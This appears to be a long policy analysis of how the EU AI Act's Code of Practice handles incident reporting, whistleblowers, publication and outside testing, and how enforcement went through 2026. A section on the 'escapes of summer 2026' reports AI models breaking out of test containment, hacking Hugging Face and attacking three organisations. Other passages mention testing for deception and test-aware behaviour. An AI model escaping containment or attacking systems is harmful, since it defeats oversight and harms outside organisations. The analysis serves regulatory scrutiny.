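The AI Act already required companies to report serious incidents, so the legal objection to outside assessment could not be raised against incident reporting. Recital 115 repeats the duty and applies it to incidents caused by a model's development as well as its use.

In the European Commission's second draft, the drafters wrote that respondents were "positive about the Commitment" and mainly wanted to know what counted as a serious incident and how to report one. They responded by setting deadlines, which they could adapt from Article 73, a provision legislators had already approved for high-risk systems.

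Companies also have less to fear from incident reports than from the other demands. The reports are confidential, and a company writes them after something has gone wrong, so they cannot delay a release as an outside test might. Industry concentrated on near misses and unconfirmed suspicions, where the Act's wording gave it a better case. It got much of what it wanted on near misses, but not on unconfirmed suspicions.

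### Guidance since July 2025

*Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (European Commission, 2025) invited comments on the September 2025 draft guidance, which left these models out. The Commission wanted reporting on high-risk systems to match, where possible, the common framework of the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries that also monitors AI incidents.

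A separate template for general-purpose models with systemic risk followed on 4 November 2025. According to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents involving general-purpose AI models* (2025), its fields match the information that Commitment 9 requires, and providers can use it to show that they comply with the Act. MLex's *EU provides template for reporting serious incidents involving AI models* (2025) reports that the Commission said the template would promote consistent and transparent reporting. The template has no field to show whether a report is the first, an update or the final one. act legal would have expected one, and the omission is small but odd because the system is built around these three kinds of report.

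In July 2026, the AI Office and Signatories discussed how information on models' real-world use could support monitoring after release, according to CADE's *EU GPAI taskforce discusses systemic risks and copyright transparency*. Better monitoring should help companies find incidents under Measure 9.1.

Even with a standard form, it is unclear how serious an event must be before a company has to report it. The Code sets a five-day deadline for reporting cybersecurity breaches, but its glossary gives precedence to the Act's definitions, and the Act's definition of a serious incident does not mention such breaches. A company whose model broke into another firm's servers without causing any of the harms listed in the Act could argue that it had nothing to report. However, the plain wording of the deadline and the Code's instruction to interpret every Measure in light of its purpose both suggest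 that the company would have to report the break-in. Hannes Bastians and Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, consider the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's models reportable but warn that future incidents may not be. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* (2026), about another incident that OpenAI did not formally report, also describes the law as unclear on the required severity.

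## Whistleblowers and publication in the final text

The final Code has no Commitment on whistleblowers. The third draft's promise not to punish staff who warn the authorities remains only as one example of a "healthy risk culture". A separate Measure still covers publication, but it requires companies to publish only summaries, and only if necessary to assess or mitigate systemic risk. Changes in the last months of drafting weakened the provisions on whistleblowers and publication more than those on outside assessment and incident reporting.

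### From a promise to an example

In Measure 8.3 of the final text, Samwald and colleagues commit companies to "promote a healthy risk culture" and to make sure that the people responsible for systemic risk take a balanced approach to it. The Measure then gives seven example indicators of such a culture:

1. Leaders set the tone, for instance by explaining the Framework to staff.
2. Staff can challenge decisions about systemic risk.
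3. Staff who assess risks have enough independence, and their incentives discourage excessive risk-taking.
4. Anonymous surveys find that staff know the reporting channels and are comfortable raising concerns.
5. Staff actively use the internal channels, and the company acts on their reports.
6. The company tells workers about its whistleblower protection policy every year and makes the policy easy to find.
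7. The company does not retaliate against people who give the authorities information about systemic risks.

The third draft's Measure on risk culture already included versions of the first five. The last two are what remains of that draft's separate Commitment on retaliation.

The difference between a duty and an indicator matters most when a company retaliates against a whistleblower. Suppose a company dismisses an engineer for sending the AI Office test results that it had left out of its Model Report. Under the third draft, the office would have needed to establish only that she had provided information about a systemic risk and that the company had punished her for it to find a breach of the Commitment. Under the final text, the office has to judge the company's risk culture as a whole, and the company can cite its staff surveys, its busy internal channels and its leaders' talks about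 the Framework. It does not have to show every indicator, because the Measure lists them only as examples and joins them with "and/or".

The dismissal would still count against the company, probably heavily. But a company with no whistleblower policy could argue that it satisfied Measure 8.3 in other ways. METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reads the first indicator the same way and concludes that the Code encourages companies to explain the Framework to their staff but does not require them to.

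The final text's wording on retaliation is better than the third draft's. It protects "any person" with information from work for the company, which would include contractors, whereas the old Commitment covered workers. It counts legal action, negative evaluations and hostile work environments as retaliation, along with dismissal and demotion. It also mentions people who publish information, although it is unclear whether they may publish to the world or only pass information to the authorities. The person must have reasonable grounds to believe the information is true, as is normal in whistleblower law. This would have been the strongest ban on retaliation in any version of the Code if the drafters had made it a duty.

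The annual notice to workers also changed. Under the third draft, companies would have told workers about any AI Office mailbox for information on systemic risks. The example in the final text concerns the company's own policy, so a worker could read the notice without learning that the AI Office accepts reports.

### What the Whistleblower Directive gives staff anyway

The chapter's only other mention of whistleblowers is in a recital, which states that Measure 8.3 is "without prejudice to" obligations under the Whistleblower Directive, the national laws that implement it, and Article 87 of the AI Act. The Code therefore does not reduce the Directive's protections. Companies with 50 or more workers must still have confidential internal reporting channels and may not punish people who report breaches of the laws that the Directive covers. How much protection staff lost with the Commitment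 depends on which cases the Directive does not cover.

The most obvious gap was that the Directive did not explicitly cover breaches of the AI Act until 2 August 2026. artificialintelligenceact.eu gives the example of an employee who reports that a model with systemic risk has inadequate cybersecurity, in breach of Article 55. The AI Omnibus, which amended the Act in July 2026, delayed other parts of it, but the delays listed in Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026) concern only high-risk systems.

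The duties for general-purpose models had applied since August 2025, so for a year staff who reported breaches could not be certain of protection. Confidentiality was the main safeguard in that period, according to eucrim. Digital Watch's *EU unveils AI whistleblower tool* reports that Karl Koch, the founder of the AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), thought the Directive's existing cover for product safety might extend to some concerns about AI. An engineer's protection could then depend on whether a lawyer could show that a new danger counted as a product safety issue. The third draft's Commitment would have applied without that argument as soon as a company was bound by the Code.

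The second gap is geographical and has no end date. The Directive protects people whose contracts come under EU law, as AIWI explains in its guide to the AI Office's reporting channel. People elsewhere can use the channel but have only whatever protection their own law offers. Koch compared this with American practice, where regulators accept tips from abroad but can do little to protect the people who send them.

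This gap is large because Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI are all headquartered in the United States, and many of the people who train and test their models work there. The third draft's promise covered "any worker", wherever they worked and whichever law governed their contract, so a company that signed it would have promised not to punish an engineer in San Francisco for writing to EU authorities.

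The third gap concerns dangers that break no rule, since Article 87 covers only infringements. Article 55 narrows this gap by requiring companies to assess and mitigate systemic risk, so an engineer who finds that her company has ignored a serious danger can usually describe that as a breach. Her position is harder if the company has followed its own rules and she thinks the rules are reckless. The company in the earlier example accepts the cyber risk of any model that completes fewer than 30% of a set of hacking tasks. If she believes that 10% would already be dangerous, she could argue that the company has failed to mitigate the risk, but she would be risking her job on a disputed reading of the Act.

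The table compares the third draft with the Directive in these cases. In all of them, the final Code provides only the indicators in Measure 8.3.

| Who reports what | Third draft's Commitment | Whistleblower Directive |
|---|---|---|
| Engineer on an EU contract tells the AI Office about a systemic risk that involves a breach of the AI Act, before 2 August 2026 | No retaliation | Protection only if the report also falls under an area already covered |
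| The same report, since 2 August 2026 | No retaliation | Protection |
| Engineer on an EU contract tells the AI Office about a systemic risk that breaks no rule | No retaliation | No clear protection |
| Engineer on an American contract tells the AI Office about a systemic risk | No retaliation | No protection |
| Engineer on an EU contract tells only her manager about a breach of the AI Act, since 2 August 2026 | No promise | Protection |

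The Directive is still the more useful of the two for many people in Europe because it covers reports inside the company, which the third draft's Commitment did not (last row).

### Whether the Code should have left the matter to the Directive

The best argument for leaving whistleblower protection to the Directive is that the Directive is binding law and applies even to companies that refuse to sign the Code. It lets an employee take her case to a national court, whereas the AI Office cannot give her job back. A second text could also confuse companies about which rules to follow, as some commenters warned during the drafting.

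The Code's stated purpose supports the same conclusion. According to *EU Commission Publishes Its Code of Practice for General Purpose AI*, a summary by the American law firm Paul, Weiss, the Code should help providers meet existing obligations "without creating new ones, extending existing ones, or imposing additional burdens". Article 55 does not mention staff, so a promise to protect people the Directive leaves out looks like an extension of those obligations.

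These arguments are a better reason to remove the second draft's long restatement of the Directive than to remove the third draft's single sentence. That sentence restated nothing, so it could hardly diverge from the Directive, and a recital could have settled any remaining doubt. The drafters had already found a legal basis for it in Article 55(1)(b), the duty to assess and mitigate systemic risk. The link to that duty is reasonable, because a company that punishes people for reporting dangers will hear about fewer dangers. Unlike the second and third drafts, the final text has no notes on what changed, and it does not explain why the drafters dropped the sentence.

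Torchio and Goodger count the removal of whistleblower protection among the most notable changes in the final text and think it weakens oversight of providers. They want the drafters to restore it at the Code's next review, by 2027 at the latest. "Removal" is slightly too strong, because the final text drops the duty but keeps the indicators.

They also complain in their brief that the AI Office receives full reports only when a model is released, and may then learn of new dangers too late. They do not directly connect this to the loss, but it is a good reason to care about it, because before release a company's own staff are among the few people who could warn the office. Many of them work outside the EU, where the Directive does not apply.

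### From documents to summaries

The third draft had already limited the duty to publish to cases where publication was necessary to assess and mitigate systemic risk. Measure 10.2 of the final text keeps the condition, as "if and insofar as necessary", and reduces what companies publish when they meet it:

| | Third draft | Final text |
|---|---|---|
| Framework | The document itself, with redactions | A summary |
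| Model Report | The report, or a summary with the methods and results of the risk assessment, the reasons for release and the safeguards | A summary with "high-level descriptions" of the results and the safeguards |
| Commercial secrets | Companies could withhold them if the harm from disclosure outweighed the benefit to society | Companies may remove sensitive commercial information, with no weighing against the benefit |
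| Safety-related redactions | Only where needed to prevent a substantial increase in systemic risk | Wherever publication would make safety or security measures less effective |
| Similarly safe or safer models | No exemption | No summary of the Model Report; no summary of the Framework if all the company's models qualify |

The condition for publication changed little. "Insofar as" lets a company limit how much it publishes, as well as whether it publishes at all. Another change makes the condition easier to meet, because publication now has to be necessary only to assess "and/or" mitigate a risk, where the third draft said "and". The changes in the table matter more. Measure 10.2 would require only a summary of a company's test methods, even if publishing them in full were necessary to reduce a risk.

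The third draft also listed three purposes for publication: improving public awareness of systemic risks, society's resilience to them, and their detection. The final text omits this list, which was the clearest support for arguing that the public needs particular information.

The publication exemption for similarly safe models is more worrying because the same models can also be exempt from outside testing. For example, the invented company releases a new flagship in November 2025 and claims that it is no riskier than its predecessor from June. If the claim holds for every risk, the company does not have to have outsiders test the new model or publish a summary. The predecessor came out before the Code, so it may have no summary either. The public might never learn that the company had relied on the exemption, let alone be able to check the comparison.

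The text is also unclear about whether Measure 10.2 exempts a model that is similarly safe for some risks but not others. The rule on six-monthly updates exempts a model only if it is similarly safe "for each identified systemic risk", but Measure 10.2 omits those words. The sensible reading is that the same condition applies. Otherwise a company could avoid publishing anything about a model with dangerous new hacking capabilities because its biological risk had not changed.

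### Who decides what is necessary

The company decides whether to withhold a summary, and it does not have to ask the AI Office first or explain the decision to the public. The office can ask for the company's reasons, because companies must keep track of key risk management decisions, and it can disagree with those reasons.

The AI Office could also settle much of the question in advance through guidance, without a new version of the Code. Under another recital, everyone has to interpret the chapter in accordance with the office's guidance on the AI Act. The office could use that guidance to state, for example, that a summary is normally necessary for any model that reaches a new risk tier.

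Without guidance, a company can plausibly argue against publishing in most cases, because the AI Office already has the full report and can act on it. This argument is weakest when the people who could reduce a risk are outside both the company and the office. For example, if a model makes it much easier to attack hospital networks, hospitals can't prepare unless they know about it. But the company might reply that it could warn them privately.

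Even a careful summary would leave out much of what the AI Office receives. The full Framework and Model Report include the company's risk limits and the reasons for them, its estimates of when its models will reach a higher risk tier, the available reports from outside evaluators, and how it expects its models to develop over the next six months.

In the example with the 30% limit, the office would see the limit, the model's score of 24% and the safety margin in the Model Report. A public summary could state that the company had tested the model's hacking ability and found the risk acceptable with its safeguards in place. Readers of that summary could not tell whether the model had passed easily or barely, or whether an outside evaluator had disagreed.

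Two provisions soften this a little. Outside evaluators keep control over publishing their findings, so they may publish results that the company leaves out, as far as their confidentiality agreements allow. A company may also give the AI Office its Framework and reports through a public link, so it can publish them in full without preparing a separate summary.

### The dispute over the legal basis

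The Commission presented the main changes to participants at a closing plenary on 3 July 2025, a week before publication. The next day, SaferAI, The Future Society, Pour Demain, the French AI safety centre CeSIA and others sent an open letter to the Commission and the chairs. According to the letter, published in the European Writers' Council's *Code of Practice* (2025), the Commission had announced "the deletion of public transparency provisions" because they had no legal basis in the AI Act. The signatories asked for a return to the wording of the second or third draft.

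Some of their legal arguments are weak. They cite Article 95 of the Act, which mentions ethical guidelines and AI literacy, but that article concerns voluntary codes of conduct for AI systems, which are a different instrument from this Code. They also appeal to the Act's aim of promoting trustworthy AI and to a right to information in the EU treaties, but both are too general to show that a company must publish a particular document.

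Article 56(2)(d) serves them better. Under it, codes of practice should cover the measures for assessing and managing systemic risks, "including the documentation thereof", in proportion to the risks. Documentation is not the same as publication, so the signatories argued that publication is itself a proportionate way to manage risk:

- It works, because outsiders can find flaws in a company's risk assessment and prepare defences against the risks that remain.
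- Nothing less burdensome would do the same job. The most limited version they could imagine was for companies to hand over the documents on request.
- It costs little, because companies have to write the documents for the AI Office anyway.

The third point is convincing about the work involved but leaves out the harm of revealing trade secrets. The second, a right to ask for a document, would have been a useful compromise because the company would no longer have made the first decision about necessity, but the final text contains nothing similar.

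The Commission's objection is somewhat persuasive against the second draft, which required publication in every case, but less so against the third, whose condition tied publication to the Act's duty to assess and mitigate systemic risk. The final text uses almost the same condition, so publication evidently had enough legal basis to stay in some form. The objection does not explain why companies should publish only a summary when the condition is met.

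It is unclear what the Commission announced on 3 July. The letter describes a deletion, but the version published a week later contains Measure 10.2. MLex's *Civil society, academics ask to enhance transparency in EU code* (2025), a summary of the letter from 7 July, says only that the final text had "limited" the transparency measures. The drafters may have restored a weaker provision in the last few days, or the signatories may have described a deep cut as a deletion. Measure 10.2 therefore cannot clearly be credited to the letter. The letter did not mention whistleblowers.

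### The MEPs' letter

On 9 July, the day before publication, a cross-party group of members of the European Parliament sent written questions to the Commission. Bertuzzi (2025), in *AI Act code of practice draws 'great concern' from EU lawmakers*, quotes their complaint about "the last-minute removal of key areas" of the Code, including public transparency. They also objected to weaker provisions on assessing and mitigating risk.

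The group included Brando Benifei, Michael McNamara, Axel Voss, Sergey Lagodinsky and Kim van Sparrentak, according to IAPP, the association of privacy professionals. In a letter that Voss posted on LinkedIn, they asked how the Commission could consider due process safeguarded if it had not consulted Parliament on such significant changes, "while most providers reportedly received the full text of the final draft".

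As the word "reportedly" indicates, the MEPs were passing on a claim they had not established themselves. Nine days earlier, Nemitz and Oueslati had made a similar but narrower claim about a few leading American companies. The two claims may come from the same source. If either is true, providers could object to specific wording in the last weeks, while civil society groups had to respond to a presentation.

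Neither the Commission nor the chairs appear to have answered the MEPs in public. The remark about the missing legal basis came before their questions and dealt only with publication. When the Code came out, Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president, said, "Co-designed by AI stakeholders, the Code is aligned with their needs". She did not say who had seen the final draft.

Two of the MEPs soon took a milder line. Benifei and McNamara, who led the Parliament's working group on the AI Act, called the Code a "compromise that retains core protections" on 16 July, according to MLex's *Leading EU lawmakers give blessing to AI Act’s code of practice* (2025). CADE's *European Parliament working group welcomes GPAI Code of Practice finalisation* reports that they also thought it balanced the demands of industry and civil society on transparency. This does not necessarily mean they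 had changed their minds about the removals. The text was final, companies had about two weeks to decide whether to sign before the rules applied, and the Code could protect people only if companies signed it. Benifei told IAPP that providers had obtained "important concessions, so there's no excuse not to uphold the Code".

### Civil society's verdicts on publication

WITNESS, which had been critical in March, was more positive about the final Code. Its policy manager, Bruna Martins dos Santos, called it "more balanced" than the drafts but remained concerned that companies' interests had come before civil society's requests on fundamental rights. The group did not comment on the whistleblower provisions.

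Some of WITNESS's praise for transparency rests on a misreading. It welcomed "detailed, publicly accessible documentation of model architecture", but Measure 10.1 requires companies to keep a detailed description of the architecture and show it to the AI Office on request, not to publish it. WITNESS also welcomed the public summary of training content, which the AI Act itself requires regardless of the safety chapter.

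Torchio and Goodger also judged the final text's publication terms too favorably. They wrote that the text preserved the public transparency requirements and that providers would have to publish summaries of their findings. They didn't mention that publication is required only when necessary, or that similarly safe models are exempt. Both readings make the public's position look stronger than it is. METR's account of the Framework summary is more accurate because it includes the necessity condition.

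## How the four provisions have worked since August 2025

Most leading Western developers signed the Code, and Meta is the main exception. It confirmed on 18 July 2025, eight days after the final text came out, that it would not sign, and it is still not on the European Commission's list of signatories. The Chinese developers DeepSeek, Alibaba and Z.ai are not on the list either. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter, which covers all four of the safety groups' subjects. It has to show by other means that it meets the Act's rules on transparency and copyright. Many of the 21 companies that signed the whole Code are probably too small to train a model with systemic risk, so the safety chapter matters mainly for a handful of them, such as Anthropic, Google and OpenAI.

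A company that does not sign the Code must still comply with Article 55. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, it must report its own measures to the AI Office and explain how they satisfy the Act, for instance by comparing them with the Code's. It may also face more requests for information and for access to its models. If no outsider had tested one of Meta's models, such a comparison should reveal that. But Meta could still argue that its internal tests were adequate, because recital 114 allows either internal or external testing.

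### What the AI Office can enforce

Since 2 August 2026 the AI Office has been able to demand documents, run its own evaluations and request corrective measures (Martino Lena, *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, 2026). The Commission can fine a company up to 3% of its yearly sales.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) reports that they went to more than 30 recipients in the US, Europe and Asia. *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (Mätzler) says that providers of models with systemic risk received additional questions about Article 55. Mätzler, whose firm represents AI providers, describes supervision before August as very cooperative. A request is not an accusation of a breach, but a formal investigation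 can follow.

In October, the Commission's Henna Virkkunen said the requests addressed issues "such as security, external evaluation and monitoring how models are used". The last two correspond roughly to the demands for outside assessment and about incidents. She did not mention whistleblowers or publication, where the final Code gives the office much less to enforce.

The office has few people for this work. Before its new powers began, 40 of its 140 staff worked on AI safety, according to Pisonero Hernández in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*. The figure was still about 40 in late September, according to a New York Times report summarised in Uuk's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (2026). That is little more than one person for each company that received a request, and far below the 100 that the Code's chairs had recommended. The office also has outside help from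 a Scientific Panel of 60 independent experts and a lead scientific adviser, Alessandro Abate of Oxford, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). They can help the office ask better questions, but they don't replace full-time staff who read Model Reports.

### How companies have used outside evaluators

The best public comparison of external testing is from November 2025, when the Future of Life Institute compared what eight developers had done with the Code's requirements. It drew on company documents and on a survey of the companies themselves. The four signatories in the comparison had all used outside testers, on very different terms:

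| Company and model | Testers | Longest access before release | Deepest access reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | UK AI Security Institute, Apollo Research | Under a week | An early version of the model, through an API |
| OpenAI, GPT-5 | Nine named organisations | Two to three weeks | A version without training to refuse dangerous requests |
| Google, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Not named | Three to five weeks | An API with the safety filters switched off |
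| xAI, Grok 4 | Not named | More than five weeks | A version without training to refuse dangerous requests |

*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) is the source of the figure for Anthropic. Only xAI clearly gave its testers 20 business days, which the Code offers as an example of enough time, not as a minimum. Google may have done so, while OpenAI and Anthropic did not. The Commission was also treating signatories leniently at the time. Gemini 2.5 Pro was on the market before the Code appeared, and Grok 4 came out in the same week, so only the Anthropic and OpenAI rows describe releases after the rules began to apply.

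The subjects of the tests matter as much as their length. GPT-5's testers covered biological and chemical weapons, hacking, deception and the automation of AI research, among other things. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the comparison lists outside tests only for misalignment, meaning behaviour such as strategic deception or acting differently when the model detects a test. For weapons and hacking, Anthropic may have relied on the exemption for similarly safe models, using one of its earlier models as the reference. If so, the justification would be in a confidential Model Report, which the public cannot check.

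The independence of the testers also varied. One of OpenAI's nine testers was the red team of Microsoft, a major investor in OpenAI, so it would be a poor choice as the only evaluator for any risk. Google paid its testers, which the Code probably allows, but Google's own experts, rather than the testers, then rated how harmful the model's outputs were and wrote the reports.

Anthropic and xAI let evaluators publish after a company review that could lead to redactions. OpenAI required evaluators to get approval before publishing pre-release findings, although METR did publish its full report on GPT-5. OpenAI also made the final decision on which excerpts appeared in its system card. These terms are compatible with the Code, which lets confidentiality agreements limit even what the AI Office receives. They also support the concern that evaluators have little bargaining power.

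Meta, DeepSeek and Alibaba had not signed the code, and the institute found no mention of outside testing for their models Llama 4, R1 and Qwen3-Max. Z.ai, another non-signatory, reported working with a Chinese state research academy and said its evaluators could publish without approval once a model was released. As stated, that rule is less restrictive than Anthropic's or xAI's.

The Code probably explains little of the signatories' lead over most of the others. Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic used outside testers before anyone required it, and a company that already does so gives up less by signing. A better test would be whether access improved between 2025 and 2026. Nobody appears to have published a later count of how many releases outsiders tested, or how many the companies treated as exempt.

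### What "appropriate" access means

Charnock and colleagues, one of whom works at Pour Demain, tried to fix a weakness in the Code's wording. The Code calls for "appropriate" access and explains that this may mean best practice, the state of the art or something more innovative. It does not specify which of these a particular model needs. The paper proposes three levels:

| Level | Access to the model | Information | Where it might suit |
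|---|---|---|---|
| AL1, "best practice" | Testers send requests and read the answers (black-box) | Minimal | Minor updates and models with low systemic risk |
| AL2, "the state of the art" | Testers also see some internals, such as the probabilities the model gives to possible next words (grey-box) | Substantial | Significant jumps in capability |
| AL3, "more innovative" | Testers can examine all the internals and train the model further (white-box) | Comprehensive | Step changes in capability, or releases that depend on the test results |

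The main argument for deeper access is that testers may otherwise miss dangers. A tester who can only send requests may not find a capability that a determined attacker could draw out, and so may report that a risky model is safe. More time and information also help testers correct false alarms, because they can rerun the tests that produced them.

Providers' objections have some basis too. A tester who sees the model's probabilities can sometimes work out its size and architecture, and one who works for several companies may carry knowledge between them. Charnock and colleagues think companies can manage these risks, for instance by giving testers an interface with access to some of the model's internals but not its weights. They also suggest a dedicated liaison officer to reduce the burden on a company's staff.

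All the access in the table of signatories is black-box by these definitions, even access to models without refusal training, because testers could only send requests and read answers. GPT-5 was OpenAI's new flagship, so it would seem to call for at least the middle level of access. The Code lists a model's internal activations among the things evaluators may need to see.

The proposal equates the lowest level with "best practice", so a company could argue that black-box tests satisfy the Code for any model. The paper's advice on when each level is suitable would prevent this, but only if the AI Office adopted it along with the labels. The lowest level may also have little use, since many minor updates will qualify as similarly safe and need no outside test.

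### The AI Office's plans for evaluators

The AI Office has started to build something close to the accreditation scheme that interface proposed in March 2025. On 15 July 2026 it presented draft criteria for evaluators to experts from 19 organisations. The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* describes the aim as a system for scoring evaluators on their qualifications and independence. Participants responded well overall but asked for clarification on several points, including how to score financial and management independence.

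A public score would make it harder for a company to reject every applicant as unqualified or to choose a friendly but weak one. This effect would depend largely on whether the office scores individual evaluators itself or only publishes the criteria. So far, the office has committed to developing and communicating "(parts of)" a system, and it describes its views as provisional.

The same document bases the role of external evaluators on Article 55(1)(b) of the Act, which sets out the duty to assess and mitigate systemic risks but does not mention external evaluators. The Commission is therefore reading more into the Act than industry accepted during the drafting, and a company that refused outside testing might challenge that reading in court.

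A second project goes further than anything in the Code. In January 2027 the office will hold a workshop on "embedded" evaluations, in which independent evaluators get long-term, employee-like access to a company's internal models, staff and documents. The European Commission's *Call for participants* asks what evaluators should be able to publish, on what grounds a company might redact or delay their reports, and whether a regulator should grade them. It also asks about models that companies use only internally, which the Code largely leaves out. Outside tests of GPT-5 finished only after OpenAI had deployed the model widely among its own staff, so an embedded evaluator might have found a problem earlier. Martino Lena reports that Hungary has proposed going further still by putting EU safety teams inside the laboratories.

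The EU's Digital Services Act may also bring in outside auditors. The Commission has designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine under the act, which requires yearly independent audits. Lena-Maria Böswald of interface, whose analysis Uuk summarises, argues that the act cannot replace the AI Act because it does not regulate how developers build or train models. An auditor could examine how ChatGPT affects elections or minors without testing whether the model behind it can help make a weapon.

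### The escapes of summer 2026

The first serious test of the incident rules came from incidents that began during the companies' own model testing. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. Anthropic reported that one of its Claude models had reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations.

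Both companies gave the AI Office documents voluntarily, but the office judged them insufficient and sent formal requests, according to Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*. That account relies on Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026), which broke the story on 14 October. The Scientific Panel then contributed questions of its own. The European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting* confirms that the office asked both companies about:

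- all instances in which their models breached containment
- whether the EU was affected
- what they had since changed in their risk assessment and their safety and security practices

According to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), the Commission also wanted to know about reports that new frontier models are becoming technically harder to monitor.

The office would not need to ask its first question, how many escapes there had been, if the companies had reported every one. This suggests that the reporting duty as written did not keep the regulator fully informed. It does not prove that either company broke Commitment 9, because an escape that harms nobody may not count as a serious incident, and a near miss alone requires no report. The first draft's duty to report near misses would probably have covered most of these cases.

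On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of both companies. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that these could open in December or slip to January. A spokesperson said only that the Commission had sent requests for information and was "currently assessing the replies".

### Whether the Act covers tests before release

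The companies' best defence is that the AI Act exempts research and, generally, the testing of a model before its release. Both escapes happened during tests, so several lawyers concluded in October that the Act did not cover the incidents. The New York Times called the Hugging Face case a "murky area" for enforcement.

People familiar with the planned investigations made the opposing argument to Bloomberg that the escapes could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. Recital 115 gives this argument some support because it extends the reporting duty to incidents caused by a model's development, which would make little sense if the whole development phase were exempt. A recital cannot override an article, though, so the exemption's wording will probably matter more if the dispute reaches a court.

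When they signed the Code, OpenAI and Anthropic both promised to report serious incidents, and the Commission focuses its enforcement on whether signatories keep their promises. But the Commission can fine a company only for breaching the Act, so if the Act does not cover a test, it cannot fine a company for ignoring the Code during that test.

OpenAI may also benefit from having disclosed its incident in July, when the Commission's first-year leniency towards signatories still applied. But the duties had applied since August 2025, so the timing is a better argument for a small fine than for no investigation.

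A broad research exemption would weaken incident reporting more than outside assessment. A company that puts a model on the market without the required outside test commits the breach at release, when the exemption ends. An escape during testing may be over months earlier, while the exemption still applies. If the company later sells the model, its risk assessment should at least cover the escape, and an investigation based on that assessment would avoid much of the dispute about whether the testing counted as research.

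Politicians disagree about whether the law is strong enough. AFP's *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?* (2026) reports the EU's view that the law is strong enough, because companies must assess and mitigate risks or face large fines or even bans. Axel Voss, one of the MEPs who had protested against the Code's late changes, said enforcement was "not on the level" he wanted, criticising the Commission's slow working methods. Faster enforcement would not remove the exemption, which would require a change to the Act or a court ruling.

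### The whistleblower channel

The AI Office now has the reporting channel that the early drafts mentioned only as a possibility. People who work with a provider can report possible violations of the Act through the office's Whistleblower Tool, and the office promises to treat the information confidentially. Separate tools let the public complain about certain AI systems and let firms that build on general-purpose models submit reports. The Commission gave no usage figures when it described the tools in August 2026, so it is hard to judge whether providers' staff trust the whistleblower channel.

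When the office opened the channel, the final Code had already dropped the drafts' requirement to tell workers about it. The tool's description also refers to "possible violations", which may discourage staff from reporting dangers that break no rule.

The Commission has given little attention to Measure 8.3, which contains the remaining whistleblower language. In October 2026 it published *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice*, a study of how to interpret Commitment 8. The study concentrates on Measure 8.1, which concerns who in a company is responsible for overseeing, owning, monitoring and checking risk, and provides a detailed checklist for it. It covers risk culture, including the indicators on retaliation, in less depth. The stated reason is that Measure 8.1 most needs clarification. For staff thinking of contacting the AI Office, Measure 8.3 needs it more,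 because it leaves open how much weight the office would give to a single act of retaliation.

One disputed case shows how hard such judgements could be. The Associated Press reported that in October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers for what it called a "breach of trust", after an investigation into how they had handled sensitive information. The three reject that account and accuse the company of putting its own interests before safety. One reported being told that the problem was the way they communicated with METR, an outside evaluator, and replied that talking to METR was part of the job. OpenAI says the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

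The dispute is about OpenAI's internal policies, and its connection with the Code is only an inference. Even the third draft's firm promise would probably not have applied, because it protected people who gave information to the authorities, and METR is a private organisation. The Code relies on outside evaluators getting information from a company's staff, but no version clearly protected staff who told evaluators more than the company wanted.

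### What companies publish

The Commission lists who signed the Code but not who has published a Framework or a summary of a Model Report. Each company decides whether publication is necessary, and the public has no central place to look up what has been published. This makes it difficult to count how many signatories have published anything because of the Code.

Published safety frameworks are weak evidence that Measure 10.2 has had an effect, because Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had all released one before the Code existed and would probably have kept publishing them without the measure. *OpenAI aligns safety practices with EU AI Act's GPAI Code* (Daws, 2026) reports that in July 2026 OpenAI set out how its safety, security and transparency work aligns with the Code. Such a description can help readers navigate a company's documents, but it does not replace a summary of what the company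 found in a particular model.

The Future of Life Institute's comparison gives some idea of what companies leave out. Google and xAI did not name their outside testers, and all of xAI's details came from its answers to the institute's survey. Several of the facts most important for judging a test, such as how long the testers had and which model version they used, also came partly from that survey. These omissions would not necessarily breach the Code, since a summary needs only high-level descriptions of the results and safeguards.

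The contents of Frameworks are becoming more important as competition increases. In July 2026 the AI Office and the signatories discussed "marginal-risk" clauses, which let a company change its safety approach because a competitor has released a capable but potentially unsafe model. According to CADE, the office wants companies to use these clauses only in exceptional circumstances and with safeguards. Outsiders can check whether companies do so only if the published summary mentions the clause and the company announces when it relies on it. The first draft would have made such checks much easier, because it made the Framework itself public by default.

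Martino Lena identifies a related gap. Companies report test results and methods, but they also decide what counts as safe, which evaluation is conclusive and when to stop testing, and they do not have to disclose these as decisions. Lena proposes a public taxonomy that would make such choices visible without dictating them. The complaint is fair with respect to the public, but somewhat overstated with respect to the AI Office, which receives each company's reasons for releasing a model. A common list of choices would also help the office compare companies' reports.

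### What civil society asks for now

In autumn 2026 the safety groups put more effort into getting the existing text enforced than into rewriting it. The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain wrote to the European Council, where the heads of the member states' governments meet, together with two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell. Uuk, whose newsletter is a publication of the Future of Life Institute, summarises their requests:

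- The EU should fully enforce the Act and the Code, and follow up its requests for information with evaluations, fines and removal from the market where necessary.
- It should build the capacity to verify what providers declare, for example about their computing power and test results.
- It should support an international Technology Stability Board for AI, which Canada has proposed.

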